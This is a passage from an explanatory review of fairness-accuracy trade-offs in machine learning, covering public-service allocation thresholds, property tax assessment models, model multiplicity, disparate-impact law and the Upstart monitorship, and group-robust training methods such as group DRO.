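These experiments confirm that biased test labels can reverse the apparent relationship between fairness and accuracy in real human judgements as well as in simulations. They don't show how often real labels are biased, because the researchers deliberately created the bias in the exam data. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) added known bias to simulated data and tested whether equalized odds could recover the best model. It did so less well when the labels were noisier in one group than in the other, or when the groups had different base rates.

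### Evidence that could settle a particular case

The bank could start by auditing its records. In the example at the start of this section, 100 of the 800 recorded defaults in group B are wrong, so rechecking a random 200 of them should reveal about 25 errors. If the bank found none, or found just as many in group A, it would have little reason to think that a fairness constraint was correcting biased labels.

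Where the original records can't be checked, an independent measure of the same thing may help, as blood tests did in the health care study. Evidence about how the label is produced can also help. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the preventive care they were offered, so the care people receive, and therefore its cost, depends on more than how ill they are.

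The bank has no repayment records to audit for applicants it turned down. It could lend to a small random sample of people its model would reject and see how many repay. This would cost some money in defaults, but it would replace an assumption about the rejected applicants with data.

If the bank knows which records are wrong, it can correct them and train a new model, so it doesn't need a constraint to compensate for the errors. A constraint is more useful when an audit has found that about an eighth of B's recorded defaults are wrong but checking all of them would be too expensive. The bank would still need to check whether the errors fall evenly across strong and weak files, because if they don't, equal opportunity may lead it to the wrong model.

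## Whether systems in use could be both fairer and more accurate

Models inside the frontier can become both fairer and more accurate. Two large studies of public services give an idea of how much real systems could improve. In one, researchers changed who got help from programmes with too few places, and in the other, they gave property tax models more information about homes.

### Four programmes with too few places

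Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four problems in which an organisation can't help everyone who needs it. For the first three, they had worked with the governments involved. For the fourth, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a charity through which teachers raise money for their classrooms, and an assistance programme they invented.

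| Programme | What the model predicts | Base rate | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 12% | 500 | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San José, California | A housing violation within a year | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for students in El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 25% | 10,000 | Students who are old for their grade, and others |
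| Help for DonorsChoose projects | Not reaching the funding goal within four months | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer and less poor schools |

They measured accuracy as precision, which in Johnson County is the share of people on the outreach list who return to jail. With a fixed number of places, a list with higher precision also has a higher true positive rate and fewer errors overall. They measured fairness as equal opportunity, meaning equal true positive rates across groups.

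With the initial models, the true positive rate in Johnson County was 50% higher for white people than for non-white people, and the gap between groups in El Salvador was as large as 250%. Every unadjusted Johnson County model in an early test had a significant gap, so the county couldn't have solved the problem by picking the fairest of them.

The researchers instead gave each group its own threshold, in four steps:

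1. Rank the members of each group by risk score, using past data with known outcomes.
2. For each person, calculate what share of their group's actual positives a list would have found by the time it reached them.
3. Fill the places in order of that share, starting with the lowest. When the places run out, the list has found about the same share of positives in every group.
4. Count the places that went to each group, and in the next period give each group that many, starting with its highest scores.

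A split that equalizes the rates on old data may not do so on new data. The researchers therefore trained models on data from one period, chose the split on the next and measured the results on a third. They repeated this for five to ten test periods in each programme.

In all four programmes, the gaps shrank substantially and precision changed by no more than one percentage point. There were too few test periods to rule out a small loss, but one point of precision is only 5 people on a list of 500. The method came from an earlier project with the Los Angeles City Attorney, described in *Predictive Fairness to Reduce Misdemeanor Recidivism Through Social Service Interventions* (2020), where the loss of accuracy was also small.

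More complicated methods did no better. Using the best model for each group closed the gap less reliably for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the Johnson County population, probably because a model chosen on so few cases can look good by luck. Adding a fairness constraint during training did not narrow the gap among the people with the 500 highest scores. Such constraints equalize error rates at the model's own threshold, which may not be the one that fills exactly 500 places.

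### Why the loss was so small

Suppose 600 white people and 200 non-white people will return to jail. A list of 500 people chosen with a single threshold includes 400 white people, of whom 242 will return, and 100 non-white people, of whom 54 will. The true positive rate is 40% for white people and 27% for non-white people.

The county now takes 40 places from the white people with the lowest scores on the list, who have a 52% risk of returning to jail. It gives these places to the non-white people who had just missed out, who have a 50% risk. The list then includes about 21 fewer white people who return to jail and 20 more non-white people who do, which brings both rates to 37%. The loss is 0.8 expected cases (40 × 2%), and precision drops from 59.2% to 59.0%.

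This works because people just above and just below the threshold have nearly the same risk. If the white people who lost places had a 55% risk and the non-white people who gained them only 30%, the county would have to move about 55 places to equalize the rates. It would then find 14 fewer people, and precision would fall by almost three points. Rodolfa and colleagues expected larger losses like this where the inputs predict much less well for one group, and on longer lists, which include people with lower scores, fewer of whom are positives.

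Some people would still be worse off, since about 21 of the 40 white people who lose their places will return to jail. The county could avoid this by adding roughly 53 places for non-white people, which would raise their rate to 40% too. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) describes giving more resources to the disadvantaged group as a common political solution, because it is often easier than asking other groups to accept less.

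### Other lists, other measures and the law

Goethals and colleagues measured how much fairness requirements lowered precision on six benchmark datasets, including COMPAS, while varying the share of people selected from 1% to 100%. Equal opportunity lowered precision by an average of 0 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and demographic parity lowered it by 0.1 to 6.9 points. The small loss under equal opportunity is therefore not limited to the four programmes, but not every fairness measure has such a small effect.

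Their results on short lists were less encouraging. On four of the six datasets, the loss was largest when few people were selected. They found a negligible loss on very short lists only when the base rate was much higher than the share selected and the model was good enough. El Salvador's programme could reach about 3% of students when 25% were dropping out, and San José's could inspect 11% of properties when 43% had violations, so both had far more cases than they could handle. A programme looking for a rare problem might see a larger loss. On the other hand, *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) argues that benchmark datasets often lack the constraints of real problems, which is a reason to give the four programmes more weight.

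Goethals and colleagues also found that when they added random noise to everybody's data, the model's predictions got worse and enforcing fairness reduced precision by less. A small loss can therefore mean that the model wasn't very accurate to begin with. But the models for the four programmes found at least about twice as many positives as random selection would have, and more than four times as many in Johnson County, so low accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

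*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which Johnson County later tested its model. Each month the county's crisis team tried to contact 100 people from high, medium and low risk tiers. In the control group, more than half of the people in the high-risk tier went back to jail within a year, which supported the model's predictions. Outreach also helped the high-risk tier most, which wasn't certain in advance because a crisis team may be unable to help somebody at high risk of jail.

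But the model ranked Black people less accurately than white or Hispanic people in the middle and lower parts of the score range. Equalizing the rates would probably reduce accuracy more if the county extended outreach to people with those scores. The trial selected people by risk tier, so it didn't test the group-specific thresholds.

Equal opportunity is also only one way to judge a programme that provides help. Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, showed that for services such as homelessness support, two reasonable standards conflict when groups respond differently to help. Suppose half of the families in each of two groups would become homeless again without support, and the best available service would cut this to 20% in one group and 40% in the other. If a city reduces both rates by 10 points, it has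 treated the groups equally when judged by improvement. When judged by how close each group is to its best possible result, it has not, because the second group has reached its best and the first is 20 points short. A threshold on a risk score can't resolve this, because the score doesn't measure how much each family would benefit from help.

The most serious obstacle in the United States is legal, and it extends beyond lending. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, argue that group-specific thresholds are also unlawful in hiring, where a 1991 law bans different cutoff scores by race or sex. They propose choosing one threshold for everyone by weighing missed cases, false alarms and the gap between groups. However, in over 80% of the configurations they tested, the number of places alone determined the threshold. If an employer has 500 interviews to offer, that number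 fixes its single threshold, so it can narrow the gap only by changing the scores.

Government programmes face limits too. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, a US public body that wants to take race into account needs strong evidence of a disparity that it created. Of the four programmes, only Johnson County's would use thresholds based on race. The other three depend on neighbourhood income, age for grade and school poverty, so this limit is a weaker objection to them.

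### Why inaccurate property taxes are unfair

Better information can change the scores without separate thresholds. The largest test of this so far is in property tax. US counties estimate what each home would sell for and tax the owner in proportion. Suppose one home is worth $100,000 and another $500,000. The assessor hasn't seen inside either and knows only basic facts such as size and age, so the estimates are too close to the average: $130,000 and $450,000. With a 1% tax, the owners pay $1,300 and $4,500, which is 1.3% of the cheap home's value and 0.9% of the expensive one's.

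A tax that takes a larger share from owners of cheaper homes is regressive. Correcting either of these errors makes the assessments both more accurate and less regressive.

Smith, Harvey and colleagues studied 26 million sales of single-family homes between 2018 and 2023 in 95% of US counties. By one of their measures, 98% of counties had regressive assessments, and counties with more accurate assessments tended to have fairer ones.

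They then built their own models in two experiments, training on earlier sales and testing on the most recent year. The first compared a sparse model, which used three facts about each home, with a rich model that used up to twelve more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of those.

In the second experiment, the starting model adjusted each county's official assessments using the date of sale. The researchers then added Census data on each neighbourhood, such as income, education and unemployment. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, while in the other nine, including Queens in New York, one improved and the other worsened.

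These percentages cover only the minority of counties where the extra information significantly changed both accuracy and fairness. A county that became more accurate with no significant change in fairness therefore doesn't count against the result. The experiments are still good evidence that accuracy gains of this kind rarely make assessments more regressive.

### When a more accurate assessment is less fair

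The researchers' counterexample is appeals, which can make assessments more accurate but less fair. Suppose a county assesses two $500,000 homes at $550,000 and $450,000, and a $100,000 home at $130,000. Only the owner of the home assessed at $550,000 appeals, and the county lowers that assessment to $500,000. The assessments are now more accurate, but the expensive homes have gone from an average of 100% of their value to 95%, while the cheap one is still at 130%. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of homes in the top fifth by sale price appealed at four times the rate of owners in the bottom fifth between 2021 and 2023.

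Smith and colleagues derived a formula for when this can happen. It uses the logarithms of prices, so that a 10% error counts the same on any home, and measures fairness by how closely assessments rise with sale prices (their covariance). If two models have the same average prediction, then:

Change in fairness = ½ × (change in the variance of predictions − change in mean squared error)

A more accurate model is therefore less fair only if the spread of its predictions has shrunk by more than its error has. New information usually widens that spread, because it helps a model tell cheap homes from expensive ones.

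The link is exact if homes with the same predicted log price sell for that log price on average. The variance of the predictions then rises by as much as the error falls, as it does for globally calibrated scores in Elzayn and Goldin's identity, so any gain in accuracy is also a gain in fairness. This makes the result in 907 of 908 counties less surprising, at least by this measure, because models that come close to meeting the condition could hardly have produced a different one.

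### Adding information and imposing equality

The two studies support different conclusions. Rodolfa and colleagues left each model's predictions unchanged and required equal true positive rates. They showed that the programmes could become fairer with almost no loss of precision. They did not show that better data would have improved both. Smith and colleagues added information and imposed no fairness requirement. The resulting gains show that many assessments are well inside the frontier, but not how much accuracy a county would lose by pursuing fairness once its assessments reached it.

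Their starting points were weak, since a model based on three facts about a home is crude and official assessments often are too. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated valuation models. The most common reason for not using one was the belief that existing methods worked at least as well, although studies have repeatedly found otherwise. Smith and colleagues accept that trade-offs may be more common in offices that are already near the frontier.

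Adding information has a legal advantage, because the Census data didn't include race. Even so, assessments fell on average in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, and tended to rise elsewhere. These are neighbourhood averages, so they can't show how individual Black homeowners would fare. Sale prices may also understate what homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods are worth. If they do, an assessment that matches the price perfectly still reproduces that bias. The Census experiment also excluded the 17 states that cap annual increases in assessments, where a better model may not change tax bills much.

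### A county that already has a good model

Cook County is a useful test because its assessor already uses an advanced model with 95 inputs, including Census data. The model uses LightGBM, software that combines many small decision trees. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues worked with the assessor's office and compared this kind of model with a simple linear regression on the same sales (*Fair Property Tax*, November 2026).

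LightGBM explained 89% of the variation in sale prices and the linear model 80%. But LightGBM was more regressive. Each time a home's value doubled, its assessment relative to its sale price fell by about 9% with LightGBM and by 1.6% with the linear model. Professional guidance recommends a fall of no more than 5%. The formula above suggests that the linear model's predictions were more spread out. The two models also processed their inputs differently, so the comparison doesn't show that decision trees themselves cause regressivity.

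The researchers then did for property tax roughly what Rodolfa and colleagues had done for outreach lists. They kept the same data and type of model, and changed the training to make the results fairer. One of their two methods multiplies each squared error by a weight:

Weight = 1 + ρ × (log price − average log price)²

Errors on unusually cheap or expensive homes now count for more, and a larger ρ strengthens the effect. With a moderate ρ, relative assessments fell by 4.5% instead of 8.8% with each doubling of home value, on sales held out from training. On sales from 2025, they fell by 6.2% instead of 10.3%.

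This hardly changed accuracy measured in dollars, but on the logarithmic scale the typical error rose by 3.1% on the first set of sales and 1.7% on the second. Expensive homes dominate the dollar measure, while on the logarithmic scale a 10% error counts the same whatever the home's price. For a tax, proportional errors seem the better guide, because an owner whose home is assessed 10% too high pays 10% too much.

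By that standard, there was a mild trade-off. The trade-off also appeared in all eight other counties the researchers tested, where both methods made valuations less regressive but increased the logarithmic error. The median increase was 1.2% with one method and 2.9% with the other, though it reached 11.1% in one county. Stronger penalties increased error more, and in Cook County the strongest one they tried raised the average error from about $76,000 to $85,000.

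The correction was also incomplete, because the typical valuation among the cheapest thirtieth of homes was still about 1.5 times the sale price. Some of that excess may not be unfair, since some of these homes sold for less than they were worth, and even a perfect estimate of market value would exceed their sale prices. The assessor's office has added the other method to its public software as an option, but the researchers haven't yet measured its effect on official assessments or tax bills.

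## Choosing among equally accurate models

In Cook County, the less regressive models had slightly larger proportional errors. Sometimes a developer can narrow a gap without losing accuracy, because training can produce many models that are about equally accurate but make different decisions. This is called model multiplicity. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) traces it to developers' choices, such as which inputs to use, which past cases to train on and what type of model to fit. Many training methods also start from random numbers, so repeating the same procedure can give a different model.

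### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the bank from the loan example trains a second model that uses rent payments instead of years in the current job.

| | Original model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 560 | 520 |
| Approved in group B | 380 | 420 |
| Loans repaid | 720 | 720 |
| Loans not repaid | 220 | 220 |
| Accuracy in each group | 80% | 80% |
| B's approval rate divided by A's | 0.68 | 0.81 |

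The bank makes the same numbers of good and bad loans as before, but the gap in approval rates falls from 18 percentage points to 10. A bank that looked only at accuracy would have no reason to prefer either model and might never notice that their approval gaps differ.

The second model approves 77% of the people in A who would repay and 87% of those in B, so it fails equalized odds, which the original model met. Multiplicity can remove a trade-off between accuracy and one fairness measure, but the conflicts between fairness measures remain.

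Two models disagree about a person only when exactly one of them is wrong, so higher accuracy lowers the maximum possible disagreement. Two models that are each 80% accurate can disagree about at most 40% of people, and at 95% accuracy the maximum is 10%. In practice, though, more accurate models don't always agree more. Black and colleagues point out that developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, which depend more on the particular training sample. That flexibility can increase disagreement as long as the models are well short of the best possible one.

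Models with similar accuracy can give conflicting predictions for many people. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) examined models trained on COMPAS data to predict violent reoffending, with accuracy within 1% of the best model. It found that 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants received conflicting predictions from at least two of these models.

This makes it harder to justify a decision to the person it affects. If an equally accurate model would have approved an applicant, the bank can't say that accuracy required it to refuse. The same is true for people in group A who lose out when the bank switches to the second model. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that nobody is entitled to have the bank choose one equally accurate model over another. That seems right, but it also means that no individual in group B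 has a claim to the second model on grounds of accuracy alone. The legal case for that model depends on how the choice affects the group.

### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

US law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which includes intentional discrimination and the explicit use of characteristics such as race, and disparate impact, which is an unjustified difference in results from a practice that looks neutral. A disparate-impact case traditionally has three steps:

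1. The plaintiff shows that a practice has a worse effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve that need with less disparity.

The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in 1971 in an employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power*. In 1989 it made the third step much harder for plaintiffs. Congress responded in 1991 by writing disparate impact into employment law and restoring the rules on alternatives that applied the day before that decision, but those rules had been unclear. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", while the federal housing department rejected that wording for housing cases.

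Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that, because of multiplicity, the lender should search for a less discriminatory model rather than leaving the search to a rejected applicant. The applicant usually has neither the lender's data nor its model, whereas the lender already compares many candidate models to find the most accurate. Measuring the approval gap for each candidate would add little work. Black and colleagues also argue that a lender can hardly call a model "necessary" if a reasonable search would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. They would therefore require the lender, as defendant, to show at the second step that it had searched.

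Under their proposal, a firm would have to collect or estimate its applicants' demographics, measure disparities, look for alternative models and record why it stopped looking. It would spend more on the search when the disparity was larger. It couldn't object that it had already paid to deploy the old model. It should also buy extra data whenever the gain in accuracy covered the cost.

This approach has a legal advantage over group-specific thresholds. A lender that compares the racial effects of several models still applies one model to everyone, so no individual's result depends on their race. Black and colleagues think this comparison therefore doesn't conflict with the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions. They accept that some other methods, such as training a model to equalize selection rates, may raise legal concerns.

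Black and colleagues say that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model "almost always exists", but they don't promise that it will be much less discriminatory. They also count models as equally accurate if the difference is too small to matter in context, but don't specify how small that is. The parties in the most detailed public test of the idea disagreed on this question.

### The Upstart monitorship

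Upstart is a US company whose models assess applicants for personal loans, partly using information about their education. In 2020, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center raised concerns that this could disadvantage people of colour. The three organisations agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, with access to Upstart's data.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reports that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. Under the monitor's method, this triggered a search for alternative models. The monitor's team tried many combinations of the model's existing inputs and adjusted the training settings. They discarded most of the resulting models because the error was too high or the approval ratios were no better, and concentrated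 on two.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 90% |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The error measure combines mistakes about default with mistakes about early repayment. Its scale is confidential, so outsiders can't tell what share of the total 4.8 points is.

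To decide how much accuracy loss was acceptable, the monitor looked at how precisely Upstart knew its model's error. Repeating the test on similar data would give an average error within 10 points of the reported one about 68% of the time. Upstart had deployed the model despite this uncertainty, so the monitor reasoned that any performance in that range must be good enough for its business. Model 2's performance fell within the range, but Model 4's did not.

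Upstart objected that the right comparison was the difference between the two models on the same test data. Upstart has the better argument on the statistical point, because if a batch of borrowers is unusually hard to predict, both models will probably do worse on it, and the alternative can still be 4.8 points behind. The monitor's range also depends on the amount of testing. With the larger number of test rounds Upstart usually runs, the range shrinks to about 5 points and Model 2 would only just have passed, although the monitor thought that range was too narrow.

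But the monitor was also making a separate point, which is that a measurable difference may be too small to matter. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Model 2 was as good as Upstart's model at identifying borrowers who would default, so much of its extra error may have concerned early repayment.
- In a test with simplified models, an alternative was 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the same years as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the team had used later data to decide which inputs to remove, so the alternative had some information about the borrowers it was tested on.
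- The estimated 3.6% fall in profit assumes that the predictions of Upstart's existing model are true, which the monitor knew they weren't. The estimate also ignores rejected applicants who would have repaid.
- Upstart usually required an improvement of at least one point before it would update its model. It evidently thought that gains much smaller than 4.8 points could be worth having.

Upstart would probably have earned more from either alternative, because it collects a fee on each accepted loan. The lenders and investors would have taken the direct losses, although Upstart depends on keeping their business.

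Upstart replaced the original model before the analysis was finished, so nobody tested Model 2 in use. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the method to future models. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the company adopted nearly all the recommendations, but not the one on acceptable accuracy loss. Upstart said its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, but the monitor did not verify this.

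The monitor writes in its final report that a trade-off between fairness and accuracy is "common" in its experience. Developers have already tuned the existing model to do well on the chosen measure of accuracy, so an alternative will often do slightly worse. The monitor thinks a lender that accepts only alternatives at least as accurate as the existing model will rarely if ever adopt one. The Upstart case is therefore better evidence that some disparity can be removed with a small loss of accuracy than that it can be removed with no loss.

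### Gaps that reopen on new data

A search can also find improvements that aren't real. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally accurate models, all of which would have an approval gap of 18 points among future applicants. In a small test sample, chance typically moves each measured gap up or down by about 3 points. If these errors are independent, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps will be around 10 or 11 points. If the bank picks that model, the gap among new applicants will still be about 18 points. In practice, the bank tests all the models on the same people, so the errors would be partly shared and the effect would be smaller. The remedy is to measure the chosen model's gap again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

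A court may not have such data. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) illustrates the problem with a deliberately absurd rule that would be useless to a lender. The rule approves everyone in the lender's old data who repaid, rejects everyone there who did not, and approves everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old data, where the outcomes are known, and has no approval gap on the new data, where the lender doesn't yet know who will repay.

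No judge would accept this rule, but Laufer and colleagues argue that no sharp line separates it from an ordinary model that overfits its training data. They conclude that a legal definition can't rely on measured accuracy and disparity alone. A court must also judge whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, partly by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original.

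In the loan example, even a perfect search could not find a model that is 90% accurate and has an approval gap below 10 points. Laufer and colleagues worked out the general limits on such a search for given group sizes and base rates, and found that in most reasonable settings a model with a smaller disparity exists.

They proved that finding the model with the smallest disparities is computationally intractable in general, meaning that no known method can guarantee an answer in a reasonable time for every large problem. A firm can still make progress, because it only needs a better model than the one it has. When they generated alternative models at random on real datasets, some had smaller disparities on new data, sometimes with no loss of performance.

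A regulator may need to decide whether a firm has overlooked a better model. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether the data contradict the assumption that no better alternative exists. An alternative counts as better only if it is at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. With little data, the test may fail to detect an existing better alternative, so passing it doesn't prove that a firm's model is the best available.

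### Federal rules in late 2026

The federal government has largely stopped requiring lenders to look for such alternatives. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule that removes disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. The rule took effect on 21 July and also restricts special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders can design for disadvantaged groups and which Upstart had proposed as another way to reduce disparities.

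Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the overhaul was the first time in nearly 50 years that the credit law's regulator had denied that the law covers disparate impact. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

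On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit seeking to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warned in April. The Fair Housing Act protects mortgage applicants but does little for people seeking most personal loans, so those borrowers depend more on state protections. California's legislature has passed a bill to strengthen the state's enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

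Employment is different because disparate impact is in the statute itself. An agency can decline to bring cases, but it can't repeal the 1991 law by changing a regulation, and workers can sue on their own behalf. An employer that refuses to adopt an equally effective hiring model with a smaller disparity therefore still runs a legal risk.

### Levelling down and minimum standards

A search that considers only accuracy and the size of a gap can choose a model that helps nobody in the disadvantaged group. Suppose the bank finds a third model that approves 480 people in A and, like the original, 380 in B. Compared with the original, it turns down 40 more people in A who would have repaid and 40 more who would not, so accuracy is still 80%. The third model has the same 10-point approval gap as the second, but the second approves 40 more people in B.

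Levelling down, where a disparity shrinks because the better-off group does worse, is easy to detect by checking each group's results separately. In the Upstart case, approval rates for Black applicants rose under both alternative models, so the smaller disparity did not come only from turning down more white applicants.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that the field has adopted strict egalitarianism by default. On this view, only equality matters, so it is better for everyone to be equally badly off than for some to be better off than others. They say that enforcing group fairness this way causes avoidable harm to everyone involved. An egalitarian could reply that levelling down increases equality but is still worse overall. However, a constraint that measures only the gap between groups doesn't account for that overall loss.

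The objection is strongest where one person's bad result does nothing for anyone else. Suppose a screening model detects 90 of 100 skin cancers in lighter-skinned patients and 70 of 100 in darker-skinned patients. A developer could satisfy equal opportunity by missing 20 more cancers in lighter-skinned patients. A minimum standard instead applies to each group's true positive rate (TPR) separately:

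TPR(lighter) ≥ m and TPR(darker) ≥ m

If m is 85%, the model has to find at least 15 more cancers in darker-skinned patients, and making it worse for lighter-skinned patients doesn't help it comply. The developer might train on more images of darker skin or refer more borderline cases to a dermatologist.

A minimum standard needs a second limit, on false alarms, because a model that marks everybody as positive would detect every cancer. It also allows a gap between groups, here of up to 15 points if the model detects every cancer in lighter-skinned patients. Somebody still has to choose m. If it is too low, it changes nothing, and if it is higher than the available data can support, the clinic has to improve the data or do without the model.

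## Whether fairness lasts when the population changes

Requiring a minimum accuracy for each group also limits how much a model's overall accuracy can fall when the mix of groups changes. For this kind of distribution shift, as opposed to deliberate attack, fairness and robustness are partly the same goal.

### Why the worst group matters

A model's overall error is the average of its error rates in each group, weighted by each group's share of the cases. Suppose a hospital has two models to choose from, and 5% of its patients belong to group 2.

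| | Error in group 1 | Error in group 2 | Overall, if group 2 is 5% of patients | Overall, if group 2 is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4% | 40% | 5.8% | 22% |
| Model Y | 7% | 10% | 7.2% | 8.5% |

Model X is more accurate today and remains so until group 2 exceeds about 9% of patients. A model's overall error is a weighted average of its error rates in the two groups, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. Whatever the mix of patients, overall error is therefore at most 10% for model Y, but could reach 40% for model X.

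This is an argument for a low error rate in the worst group, not for equal error rates. Raising Y's error rate in group 1 to 10% would close the gap, but the hospital's highest possible error rate would still be 10%.

The groups can also be split by outcome, which gives four in the loan example: repayers and defaulters in each of A and B. The bank's original model misjudges 20% of each group, so its accuracy is 80% under any mix of the four. The cap doesn't apply to precision, which is why the recession in the earlier example lowered precision in B but left accuracy unchanged.

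### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this argument into a training method. They studied spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold for most training examples but not all. They pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds were on water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

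Ordinary training minimises the average loss. Those 56 images are about 1% of the average, so a network can do very well by looking mostly at the background. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the loss of whichever group had the highest. Their method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), repeats three steps:

1. Take some training examples and measure the loss in their groups.
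2. Give more weight to the groups with high losses.
3. Adjust the network, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight.

Developers have to know the group of every training example, but the finished model doesn't need to know anybody's group.

At first group DRO did little, because a large network can memorise its training data, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves no worst group to prioritise. When networks were trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either group DRO or ordinary training. The researchers had to prevent memorisation, either by penalising large weights or by ending training early. A network that can't fit every example gets some wrong, and the training method determines which ones. With early stopping, ordinary training classified 6.7% of the worst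 bird group correctly, and group DRO classified 86.0% correctly.

They also compared group DRO with a simpler remedy, showing the network equal numbers of examples from each group. In the third dataset in the table, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Words like "never" are common in its contradictions, so a network can learn to look for those words instead of comparing the sentences.

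| | Ordinary training | Equal numbers from each group | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, average accuracy | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Birds, worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour, average accuracy | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour, worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentences, average accuracy | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Sentences, worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

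Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. The averages are for the same mix of groups as in training, so this is the same choice as between models X and Y. Whether group DRO is less accurate depends on the mix of groups in the population where the model will be used.

### What later work changed

Later researchers found ways to get most of this benefit with fewer group labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) showed that it is often enough to train a network in the ordinary way and then retrain only its last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction. The idea is that the network has learned what a waterbird looks like, but its last layer gives too much weight to the background. Retraining uses a separate set of images with equal numbers from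 each group. As *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) points out, group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, which can be expensive.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tested the method on images of birds and skin. In the skin images, the misleading clue was a patch. Accuracy on malignant growths without a patch rose from 64% to 86%, but accuracy on benign growths without a patch fell significantly, so some of the improvement came with more false alarms.

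Last-layer retraining also seemed to work when the separate images were as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining on such data gave no improvement. The methods that had appeared to succeed without balancing the groups were balancing them indirectly, for example by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. The researchers had first suspected a subtle effect of how networks are optimised, but their experiments didn't support it.

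Giving more weight to the mistakes can also partly replace group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) compares group DRO with a method of this kind that used no group labels for the training data. The method classified 86.7% of the bird group where it did worst correctly, against 91.4% for group DRO. On a dataset for detecting toxic online comments, the worst-group scores were close, at 69.3% and 70.0%. The method still needed group labels on a smaller set for tuning.

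Researchers have since turned to the training data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) studies how each group's share of that data affects robustness, and cites work suggesting that equal shares don't always help.

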